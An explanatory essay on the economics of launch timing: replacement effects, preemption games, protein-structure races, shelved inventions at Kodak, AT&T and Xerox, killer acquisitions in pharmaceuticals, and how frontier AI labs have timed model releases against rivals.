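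In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) tried to separate these explanations by studying the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He estimated how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones, what the drives cost to make, and, from when firms switched, how much they must have spent on switching. Then he simulated the industry with one incentive removed at a time. To measure how far established firms lagged behind entrants, he compared the percentage of each group that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the early years.

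| Simulation | Entrants' lead over established firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All incentives included | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal costs of changing over | 51.7 |

Igami removed cannibalization by splitting each established firm into two independent companies, one for old drives and one for new ones, which cut the delay roughly in half. He removed preemption, or launching early to get ahead of a rival, by having firms ignore the effect of their own launches on other firms, which made the delay about 60% longer. The two effects were therefore similar in size and worked in opposite directions. Established firms also had lower costs of changing over, so high costs don't explain why they were late. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization.

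These figures depend on the model being right, and Igami could not calculate standard errors for the costs of changing over. The industry was also crowded, with 178 firms over 23 years, so it is a poor example of a firm far ahead. It does suggest that cannibalization can delay a launch even when a firm has many rivals.

Processors for personal computers are a closer match, because Intel had only one serious competitor, AMD. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the two firms' choices of prices and research spending, along with consumers' decisions about when to upgrade. It estimates that without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year.

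This happens because a processor lasts for years. Once most people have one, even a monopolist Intel could only sell them another if it were better than the one they own. Without AMD, Intel could also charge more for each upgrade, which would make research more profitable.

The result has exceptions. In a conference version of the paper, Gordon and Goettler (2010) found that competition speeds up innovation if buyers care a lot about quality and not much about price. In the abstract for another version, Goettler adds that the same happens if the market is growing fast. Both conditions seem to fit AI models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15, while a 1% higher price reduces it by only about 0.7%. They warn that they may have underestimated the price effect, because expensive models may have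 advantages their data don't capture. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year.

### Customers who own nothing

AI labs mostly charge a monthly subscription or a price for each use. A customer who is happy with last year's model has to keep paying to use it, so a lab doesn't need to improve the model to keep earning money from it. A dominant lab therefore lacks the pressure to win repeat sales that would keep Intel innovating as a monopolist. It is more like Arrow's monopolist, which earns 400 every year whether or not it changes anything.

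Subscriptions make the replacement effect particularly strong. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot still pays $20 after the lab upgrades the model. The lab earns more only if the upgrade attracts new subscribers, stops some from leaving, or leads some to move to a more expensive plan. If the new model costs more to run, the lab could make less profit from its existing subscribers. When customers pay by usage, however, the lab can charge more for the better model, and customers may also use it for more work.

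On the other hand, a lab's profit from its existing model is less secure than a chipmaker's. Intel keeps the money from a chip it sold last year even if AMD then launches a better one, but a lab's subscribers can leave at the end of the month, and a developer on OpenRouter can switch to another model by changing one line of text.

### Whose customers does a new model take?

The three launches that Fradkin studied had different effects. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of rival models did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, but use of the models Fradkin compared them with, including Google's own, did not obviously fall. He suggests that the Gemini models expanded the market. However, daily use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold during the three months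 he studied, so a model could have lost many potential customers to Gemini without its total use falling. The early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free, with limits on each customer's use.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of growth by measuring each model's share of the market, and cover a much longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model typically lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. For the 28 leading models still on sale after a year, newer models from other labs took about four fifths of the lost share. The same lab's newer models took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer. The estimate for rivals depends on which older models are used as the baseline, and falls to 53% with one choice.

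So most of the share that an old model loses goes to rivals. But a lab deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how many of that model's customers would otherwise have used its old one, which depends on the lab's size. In the simplest models of demand, a new product takes customers from existing products in proportion to their market shares. A lab with 10% of the market would take about a tenth of its new customers from its own products, and a lab with 80% would take about four fifths, so a large lead in sales strengthens the replacement effect.

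A dominant lab also has fewer customers left to win. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving a model's capability by half a standard deviation multiplies the odds that a customer chooses it by about four. If a lab with 10% of the market replaced its old model with one that much better, its share would rise to about 30%, a gain of 20 percentage points. A lab with 80% would gain 14 points, and one with 90% only about seven. To earn much more, a dominant lab would have to raise its prices or find new uses for its models.

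Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest example in the data. In early 2025 it had more than 80% of revenue on OpenRouter, and it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the new model even though most of the spending there already went to Anthropic. Comparable rival models came out in the same weeks, so Anthropic may have expected to lose those customers anyway. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Fradkin estimates its total revenue at about $85,000 to $200,000 a day in early 2025, and its data exclude ChatGPT and other apps that labs run themselves. In those apps, labs usually make a new model the default at launch, so it replaces the old one almost at once.

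The replacement effect assumes that the old product's profit would continue without a new release, which is often not true for AI models. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a model loses share at the rate θ(1 − s)g, where s is its share, g is how much rivals improve in a year, and θ is how strongly customers respond to capability. They estimate θ at 2.74. If rivals improve by one standard deviation a year, a model with a 10% share would, at that rate, lose more than 90% of its share in a year, and a model with a 47% share would lose about 77%. A bigger lead slows the decline, but a lab that stops releasing still loses most of its share as rivals improve.

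A leading model's revenue may hold up better than its market share. The median leading model still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less on OpenRouter than soon after launch, because the whole market there had grown. If that market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would have been 67% to 78%. How long a lab can wait to release a better model also depends on what its customers use the current one for. A leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes about seven months to halve and its share of translation does not decline during the first year.

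## Does competition make firms launch finished work sooner?

A firm with a product ready to sell can often improve it by delaying the launch to run more tests, fix faults or add features, but a rival may launch first. Economists model this choice as a preemption game, in which each player decides when to move, the reward for moving grows with time, and the first to move gets more than the second. The preemption game is the economic model of competition closest to a lab's decision about when to release a trained model.

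### The value of one more month

If the firm waits another month, it gains whatever value the extra work adds to the product. Its expected loss is the chance that a rival launches in that month, multiplied by the value of being first. The firm should wait as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss.

Suppose the next month of work would add 10 to a product's value, after subtracting the sales lost in that month, and each further month would add 80% as much as the one before (8, then 6.4, and so on). Being first is worth 30. A close rival has a 20% chance of launching in any month, so each month of waiting means an expected loss of 6. The firm works for three more months and then launches, because a fourth month would add only 5.1. A distant rival has a 5% chance of launching in any month, so the expected loss is 1.5 a month and the firm works for nine months before launching. By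 then it has added 43 to the product's value, compared with 24 if the rival is close.

The result depends just as much on what being first is worth:

| Value of being first | Wait with a close rival | Wait with a distant rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 months | 17 months |
| 30 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 60 | None | 6 months |

All else equal, a firm always waits longer if its rival is further away. But a firm with a distant rival and a lot to gain from being first launches sooner than a firm with a close rival and little to gain.

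### Rivals that can see each other

This example treats the rival's chance of launching as fixed. In reality, the rival makes the same calculation, which can lead both firms to launch much earlier.

Suppose two firms are developing the same product. The first to launch earns 10 for each month of development, up to 120 after a year, and the second always earns 40. Each firm would like to launch first at month 12. But a firm that expects its rival to launch then does better by launching just before, and a rival that expects this does better by launching slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies all the way back to month 4, when the first firm earns 40, the same as the second. Neither wants to launch earlier than that, so customers get a product with four months of development instead of twelve.

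Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms choose when to adopt a new technology, the threat that the other will adopt first leaves both with equal profits. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, which is the best outcome they could share. With more than two firms, profits are not generally equal. AI has at least three leading labs, so the two-firm result may not apply to them.

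### Hidden progress

Labs can't see each other's internal models. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) analyzes a race between two firms, each improving its innovation in random steps that the other can't see. Staying in the race costs money, and either firm can end it by patenting what it has.

In the equilibrium they describe, a firm patents once its innovation passes a quality threshold, which falls over time. The longer a rival has gone without patenting, the more time it has had to improve its innovation and the more likely it is to be about to patent, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable innovation. If the race goes on long enough, each firm acts as if its rival's next improvement, however small, will be enough to make the rival patent.

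However, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race ends later on average when firms keep their progress secret than when it is public. If firms can see each other's progress, the fear of preemption builds on itself, as in the example with the 12-month product. The pressure builds more gradually when neither firm knows whether the other is about to move. Even so, a firm with a hidden rival hurries more than it would with no rival.

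A firm that is far ahead may be an exception, because it would wait longer if it could see how far behind its rival was. Suppose the firm in the first example can't tell whether its rival is close or distant, and at first thinks both are equally likely. Each month that the rival doesn't launch makes the firm more confident that the rival is distant. If being first is worth 30, the firm waits six months. If the rival really is distant, the firm has acted as if the rival were closer, launching three months earlier than it would have if it had known the distance.

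In that example, a rival's silence is reassuring because the firm doubts that it has a serious rival at all. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, silence is alarming because the firm knows that a rival is steadily improving, so a launch is probably getting closer. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, studied players who enter at secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. They found that the competitive pressure does not simply rise or fall over time. Frontier labs know that their main rivals are training new models, so a long silence should usually make them more nervous.

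*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have private breakthroughs and decide how long to develop them before publishing. The more efficient of two researchers always waits longer. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that a leading lab can wait to release its models. But a lab could be ahead because of one lucky training run rather than because it is more efficient.

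### Evidence from protein structures

These models are hard to test on ordinary companies because outsiders rarely know when a product was ready or how good it could have been. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) could measure both in structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, exposing it to X-rays and fitting a structural model to the results. They deposit their structures in the public Protein Data Bank, which records the dates and scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the data.

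In their model, a scientist who spends time m on a project expects a payoff of e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πF + (1 − π)S]. P is the project's importance, Q(m) is the quality reached after time m, and r is the discount rate. The scientist finishes first with probability π and gets a share F of the credit, or finishes second and gets a smaller share S. The best time to stop is when the percentage gain in quality from a little more work equals the discount rate plus the percentage fall in expected credit. P cancels out of this condition, so scientists rush important projects only because those projects attract more competitors.

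Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before. They counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited the same or nearly the same protein by the time the first team's structure became public. University and company scientists were in such races about 8% of the time. This measure is imperfect because a scientist may fear a rival who doesn't exist or be unaware of one who does. So for their main results, they used what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations each structure would get. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

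The important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner (a typical structure took 1.8 years), and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Part of the quality gap could be because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size reduced it by only about a tenth. The gap also appeared among structures from the same lead scientist.

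Structural-genomics groups provide a better check. These publicly funded teams aim to solve as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to care about being first. If work on important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder, its quality should have fallen as much for these groups as for other teams. It fell by much less, and the groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two kinds of team as the effect of competition.

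They also compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Finally, they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was very likely to be working on it and others that this was very unlikely.

| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
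| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival very likely and very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score on a list of planned checks |

Of these comparisons, only the survey randomly assigned who faced competition. It shows a large effect on speed and a small one on care, but it measures what scientists expect to do, and only about a tenth of those contacted completed it. A larger version with 8,237 researchers from several sciences found that competition shortened projects in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

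The result for structures that were actually in a race fits less well. They took about five months less than others, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein expected a weak result because an observed race is a poor measure of how much competition the scientists thought they faced. That is plausible, but it means the evidence on quality comes from less direct comparisons than the evidence on speed.

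The best version of each protein that later teams deposited closed about three quarters of the quality gap. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant growing a new crystal and repeating the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower part of that range is more believable, because the highest figure counts every repeated structure and some scientists would probably have repeated the work without a race.

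Scientists may be rushing more than they need to. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, scientists thought that losing would reduce a project's citations by 59%, but the actual reduction was just over a third as large. In the first example, a firm with a close rival launches at once if it believes being first is worth 60, but it should wait three months if the true value is 30. A lab that overestimates the value of being first would likewise launch too early.

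This research shows that people finish sooner when they think they have a rival. It doesn't measure how far behind the rival is, so it can't show how much longer a scientist with a six-month lead would wait than one with a two-month lead.

### Letting a rival go first

Sometimes a firm does better by going second, because it can learn from the rival's launch. Suppose being first is still worth 30, but seeing how customers react to the rival's product would save the firm from a mistake costing 40. A launch by the rival now leaves the firm 10 better off. Waiting a month is worth an extra 2 with a close rival, on top of the improvement to the product, but only an extra 0.5 with a distant one. So the closer the rival, the more reason the firm has to wait.

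*Negative Results in Science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti) studies two players who each collect evidence on whether the same risky project is worth doing. A player about to invest must consider why the other hasn't yet, since the other may have found bad news and kept it private. Both therefore wait for more evidence before investing, and they wait longer when findings are more likely to stay private. The paper cites Krieger (2021), who found that when one drug company dropped a project, others using similar technology became more likely to drop theirs, even though they now had less reason to fear being beaten.

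An AI lab could learn from a rival's launch whether there is demand for a new ability, whether safeguards hold up against determined users, and how governments respond. This mostly gives followers a reason to wait, because a lab far ahead would have to let a rival catch up before it could learn much.

### Improving a product after launch

Hill and Stein explain that rushing does little harm if later work can build on the first version. Their example is Charles Sibley, a biologist who published a survey of proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published a year earlier with only 350 species, he or someone else could have added the rest later without repeating anything. By contrast, improving a blurry protein structure usually means starting again.

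AI models are in between. A lab that runs its own model can change the app around it, tighten its safeguards or train it further while customers are using it. But if a problem comes from the original training run, the lab may have to train a new model. An update also can't undo harm users have already done.

A lab gains less by waiting if it can make some improvements after launch. Suppose the firm in the first example could add half of each month's improvement as easily after launch as before it. Delaying the launch for another month would then gain 5 instead of 10, and later months' gains would also be halved. If being first is worth 30, a firm with a close rival launches immediately instead of after three months, and a firm with a distant rival launches after six months instead of nine.

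But being first is also worth less if rivals can improve their models quickly. In most preemption games, the first move ends the contest or settles who gets the larger prize, but an AI lab that launches second can still overtake the first with its next model. If being first were worth only 10 in the example with updates, the firm would wait five months with a close rival and eleven with a distant one, longer than in the original example. So a firm that can update its model doesn't always launch earlier, even when a rival is close.

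## Why did Kodak, Bell Labs and Xerox leave inventions on the shelf?

Companies sometimes keep working inventions off the market for years. Famous examples are Kodak's digital camera, the answering machine built at AT&T's Bell Labs, and the printers and computers developed at PARC, a Xerox research center in California. All three companies dominated their main markets, which fits the replacement effect, but regulation, poor organization and honest doubts about demand also played a part. Each company eventually sold something similar to what it had held back.

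### Kodak's digital camera

Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, got the first portable digital camera working in December 1975. Recording a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels onto a cassette took 23 seconds, and displaying it on a television took another 30, according to Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975*. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson describes the reaction of Kodak managers as "curiosity and skepticism". Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it.

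Kodak had no close rival at the time. It dominated amateur photography, and no company showed the public a camera that worked without film until Sony presented a prototype called the Mavica in August 1981.

Kodak's managers worried about film. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that in the late 1970s Sasson's supervisor asked the head of their division whether work on the camera should continue. The division head answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." By 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital technology to replace film in the 2000s.

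The worry made financial sense, because Kodak sold cameras at low margins and made its money on film. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer's film brings in $20 of profit a year, while a digital camera brings in $30 once and lasts five years. Kodak then loses $70 over five years on each customer who switches. In Arrow's example, a finished invention raised the monopolist's profit, but here launching lowers it, so Kodak has a reason to shelve the product even if launching is free. Once the customer is about to buy a Sony, however, Kodak will lose the film profit anyway, so it makes $30 if it sells the customer a digital camera and nothing if it doesn't.

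The camera was also nowhere near good enough to sell. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, Kodak's managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photos on a television, and thought the pictures too coarse and the camera too expensive. In the 1980s, four fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and their pictures were as sharp as those of a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels. Digital cameras took a long time to reach that standard:

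| Year | Camera | Pixels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Kodak prototype | 10,000 | Not for sale |
| 1981 | Sony Mavica prototype | 279,300 | $660 (Sony's estimate) |
| 1986 | Canon RC701 | 380,000 | $2,595 |
| 1987 | Kodak camera for science and industry | 1.4 million | $11,500 to $18,000 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS, for professionals | About 1 million | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| 2002 | Kodak DCS Pro 14n, for professionals | 14 million | $4,995 |

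Sony's experience is the best evidence that Kodak's doubts were reasonable. Sony had no film business to protect, yet it took six more years to bring its camera to market, partly because of the same problems with picture quality and price. By then the main customers were newspapers, which wanted to send pictures over telephone lines.

Kodak responded to Sony's demonstration a year later with a device that scanned film and displayed the pictures on a television. Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986, and in 1994 it made a camera for Apple that sold 80,000 units in a year. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* therefore rejects the popular story that Kodak failed to see digital photography coming.

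Some of these products were also meant to sustain film sales, such as the Photo CD, which stored digital copies of pictures that customers still took on film. In their 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak's managers tried to postpone the shift to digital in their most profitable markets. Their account relies partly on interviews with 23 Kodak veterans, who have an interest in looking farsighted, but company records and forecasts from the time support it.

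An earlier launch probably would not have saved Kodak. The company led the digital photography market for a while, but that market was much less profitable than film. More than 70 firms had entered it by the end of 1998, and competition pushed prices down. Kodak's digital business did not break even until 2003, by which time film sales were falling, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### AT&T's answering machine

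Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. AT&T did not offer its customers an answering machine for another 17 years. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* draws this account from the work of Mark Clark, a historian of technology who studied how AT&T suppressed magnetic recording.

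AT&T's executives thought that people would say less on the telephone if the other person might be recording them. One wrote in 1930 that a recording device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". The American Telegraphone Company, which had tried to sell an early recorder, claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business. American Telegraphone had failed and blamed others, so it may have exaggerated the figure, but the executive's letter shows that the fear was real.

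AT&T also had a reason to protect the answering services that rented its switchboards, because an answering machine would have competed with them. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* explains that from 1936 a customer could forward calls to one of these services, where an operator wrote down messages.

No rival could force AT&T to act, because AT&T decided what customers could connect to its lines. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) dates the end of its monopoly on attachments to 1956. Answering machines that used phonographs had existed since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), which cites Clark. Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000) reports that the machine AT&T finally offered in 1951 itself used two phonograph turntables,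 so AT&T had not spent those 17 years waiting for magnetic recording to improve.

Regulation helped AT&T keep other companies' answering machines off its lines, because for some years the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, banned them too. Regulation may also have made AT&T cautious about new businesses. *Mother of Invention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the more products the company offered, the more would-be competitors could complain. That could explain why AT&T did not start selling tape recorders to the public, but not why it blocked other companies' answering machines.

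The 1956 consent decree, which people sometimes blame, came 22 years after the trial at Bell Labs, so it can't explain a decision from the 1930s. The decree settled a government antitrust suit by confining AT&T to the regulated telephone business and making it license its patents.

AT&T may have been wrong about its own interests. It usually couldn't charge for a long-distance call that nobody answered, so answering machines might have raised its revenue. But for a long time, few people wanted one. The best machines cost $800 to $900 in the 1970s, and sales took off only in the 1980s, when the average price fell below $100. The ban made it hard to find out earlier what customers would pay for.

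Competition came from outside the telephone business. By 1940, the German companies AEG and BASF had developed a good recorder that used coated plastic tape instead of Bell Labs' steel tape. American soldiers brought some of these recorders home after the war, and MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* describes how the radio, music and film industries soon adopted magnetic recording. AT&T's telephone monopoly was unharmed, but the company had neglected its early work on tape while a new industry grew up elsewhere.

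Bell Labs published the research in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937), three years after the trial, so other engineers could learn from it even though customers couldn't buy the technology.

### Xerox's laser printer and the Alto

Xerox made its fortune from the 914, a copier it introduced in 1959 and leased to offices, charging by the copy. In 1967, Xerox physicist Gary Starkweather realized that a laser could write a computer's output directly onto a copier's light-sensitive drum. The Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* reports that Xerox wasn't interested, so in 1971 he moved to PARC, a Xerox lab far from headquarters, and had a printer working within a year.

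PARC used a version of this printer in its offices for several years. Xerox launched a commercial model, the 9700, in July 1977. According to Xerox (2017), it regularly brought in more than $1 billion a year. Xerox was slow to launch the printer but didn't shelve it, and the five years it took was not especially long for a machine of that size and complexity. IBM and Canon also developed laser printers, so Xerox never had the market to itself.

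PARC's other famous invention was the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and overlapping windows, which it finished in 1973. Xerox built Altos for its own researchers and never sold them widely. In 1981 it launched a related computer, the Star, which was expensive and sold poorly. Apple used similar ideas in the Macintosh in 1984. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* lists the Macintosh among the products that grew out of PARC's work.

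The replacement effect doesn't explain this pattern well. Xerox had no personal computer business to lose, so it should have been more willing to sell the Alto than the laser printer, which was much closer to its copiers. But it embraced the printer. ETHW, an online history of engineering, offers a simpler explanation. Xerox understood copying and printing, but it had left the computer business in 1975, and few people there could judge what the Alto was worth. The laser printer, the 9700, also took little business from Xerox's copiers because it was for data centers that printed in bulk.

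Xerox's copier business is a better example of how a company with a long lead can fall behind without noticing, because it has no close rivals to compare its work with. Xerox engineers were working on an expensive machine, code-named Moses, for feeding documents into a copier automatically. In April 1976, Kodak brought out a simpler and cheaper one. David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, wrote that "it was as if the atomic bomb had been dropped at Xerox". Until then he had thought that Xerox's engineers were doing as well as anyone could. In the 2025 article, Vinokurova and Kapoor describe how Kodak's entry pushed Xerox to become a leaner and more aggressive competitor.

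### The inventions nobody missed

Historians write about the shelved inventions that later turned out to matter, so these stories are poor evidence that holding an invention back is usually a mistake. Suppose that large firms shelve 100 inventions, and five of them later make a fortune for somebody else. The five become business-school cases, and the other 95 are forgotten. Anyone who reads only the cases will think the firms were wrong every time, although they were right 95% of the time.

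The selection also hides cases in which a firm shelved something valuable and no rival ever came up with it. The firm kept its old profits, and outsiders never learned what they had missed. These are the cases in which a big lead did allow a firm to hold back, and they are the least likely to leave a record. A handful of dominant companies also can't show whether dominance led them to shelve inventions, because companies with many rivals abandon projects too. To find out, researchers need data on all the projects in an industry, including those that were abandoned.

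### Patents that never become products

Patents are public whether or not anyone uses them. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) uses software to compare the text of patents with detailed descriptions of consumer goods. The product data came from shop scanners, so the comparison could show whether a company's patents led to anything people could buy.

Firms usually introduced new products after filing a patent, but the link was weaker for larger firms. Market leaders' patents also brought in revenue beyond what their new products explained, and were associated with a larger drop in new products from competitors. This fits a model in which leaders patent ideas partly to keep competitors from using them. Filing a patent costs little, while launching a product is less attractive to a leader because it would replace some of the leader's existing sales. More than half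 of all new products came from firms without patents, so a method based on patents misses much innovation.

An earlier version of the study, by Moreira, Argente and Hanley (2023), estimated that 62% of patents never lead to a product, and that these patents reduce the rate at which newer products displace older ones by 2.5%. That reduction is small, and it is a better guide to the harm than the 62% figure, which covers firms of every size and must include many bad ideas.

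An AI lab would gain less from this strategy, since withholding a model doesn't block rivals as an unused patent does.

### Drug projects that stop after a takeover

A dominant firm can also shelve somebody else's invention by buying it. In the earlier example, a monopolist earning 400 a year left a better production method unused, because launching it would cost 300 a year and add only 225. An outsider with the same method would earn 400 a year before launch costs and 100 after them, and would leave the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 400 a year to buy the outsider's method, and the outsider would accept anything above 100. After the purchase, the monopolist would still have no reason to launch it.

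Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behavior among drug companies. Drug development suits this kind of study because companies have to report on their projects at each stage, and the records include the failures. An earlier draft of the paper describes data on more than 35,000 projects from more than 6,700 companies over 25 years, with each project followed until it reached the market or stopped.

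Cunningham and colleagues found that drug projects were less likely to continue after a takeover when they overlapped with the buyer's own products than when they did not. The comparison is needed because many drug projects fail on their merits, so a project stopping after a takeover isn't enough to show that the buyer was protecting an existing drug. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left, which is when it had the most profit to protect.

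A buyer with a similar drug knows the field and may spot a weak project sooner, which could innocently explain part of this. But it wouldn't explain why the buyer's competition and remaining patent life matter. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the suspicious takeovers were unusually common just below the size that brings antitrust scrutiny. They conservatively estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were made to end a competing project.

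This is stronger evidence than the three histories offer that firms with weak competition suppress good products to protect their profits. It also suggests that the practice is fairly rare, since fewer than one in ten takeovers fit the pattern. A frontier lab could hardly suppress its main rivals' products this way, because those rivals are far too big to buy quietly.

### A withheld model can still be useful

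Holding its camera back protected Kodak's film profits but brought the company no other benefit. Kodak's digital patents later brought in large license fees, but only after other firms had built a market.

Bell Labs and Xerox got slightly more out of their inventions than Kodak did. Callers to Bell Labs left messages on the answering machine, and PARC's researchers printed documents on the laser printer for years before anyone could buy one. But an office printer only saves its owner some time and money, and does very little to help design the next printer. A lab that withholds an AI model also gives up sales, but it can still use the model to help build the next one.

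## Have AI labs timed their launches to answer each other?

Kodak and AT&T could shelve inventions for years because no rival was about to sell something similar. Frontier labs have several close rivals and often launch models within days of each other. News reports tend to describe these launches as answers to one another, but labs that launch many models a year will sometimes pick the same week by accident. Better evidence that a lab was answering a rival comes from memos, executives' statements and insiders who know when the lab had originally planned to launch.

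The episodes below are the most telling ones since late 2022.

| Date | Launch | Nearest rival event | Evidence about the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 30, 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Anthropic was working on a chatbot | Insiders describe an order to hurry |
| Feb 6, 2023 | Bard (Google) | ChatGPT, 68 days earlier | Reported alarm at Google, but nothing on the date |
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic) | Same day | None known |
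| Feb 15, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 (Google) and a preview of Sora (OpenAI) | Same day | None known |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Google's I/O conference, the next day | Insiders say leaders fixed the date, but not why |
| Jan 20, 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) and Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot), both Chinese | Same day | None known |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Grok 4.1 (xAI), the day before | None known |
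| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days earlier | Insiders say OpenAI moved the date up, and an executive denied part of this |
| Jul 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), a month earlier | OpenAI delayed it at the US government's request |
| Early Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | All within 72 hours | None known |
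| Sep 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | About an hour apart | Insiders say Anthropic was considering a launch to counter Astra |
| Nov 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), eight days earlier | Same price as Fable 5.2, but nothing on the date |

### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bard

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 and let some people try a limited version in 2022, but did not turn it into a product. Google seemed to have a large lead at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 because it was "very worried" about how far ahead Google was.

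ChatGPT may have been a hurried answer to a rival. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. On this account, OpenAI hurried because it had heard about a rival's hidden project, before Anthropic had launched anything, as economic models of secret races would predict.

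After ChatGPT's success, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that it could threaten the company's search engine, according to Goldman (2025), and Google reportedly declared a "code red". On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented its own chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March.

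Google showed signs of haste. In its promotional demonstration, Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Fortune wrote that the new products at Google's I/O conference that May seemed rushed out to match Microsoft and OpenAI.

Google kept LaMDA from the public for more than 20 months, then announced Bard, a product based on it, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's success. This is probably the best example of a leading lab holding back a model until a competitor forced it to act. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted chatbots and would put up with their mistakes, which made Bard less of a risk to its reputation. Google might have launched a chatbot for that reason even if it had not feared losing customers.

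### The day before Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that Google's I/O conference began the next day, and The Information wrote that OpenAI may have managed to "steal some thunder". Google announces the date of I/O well in advance, so OpenAI must have known about it. With about 260 working days in a year, few launches would fall on the day before I/O by accident. But Google holds several events a year and OpenAI makes several launches, so some dates could match by chance, and people notice only the ones that do.

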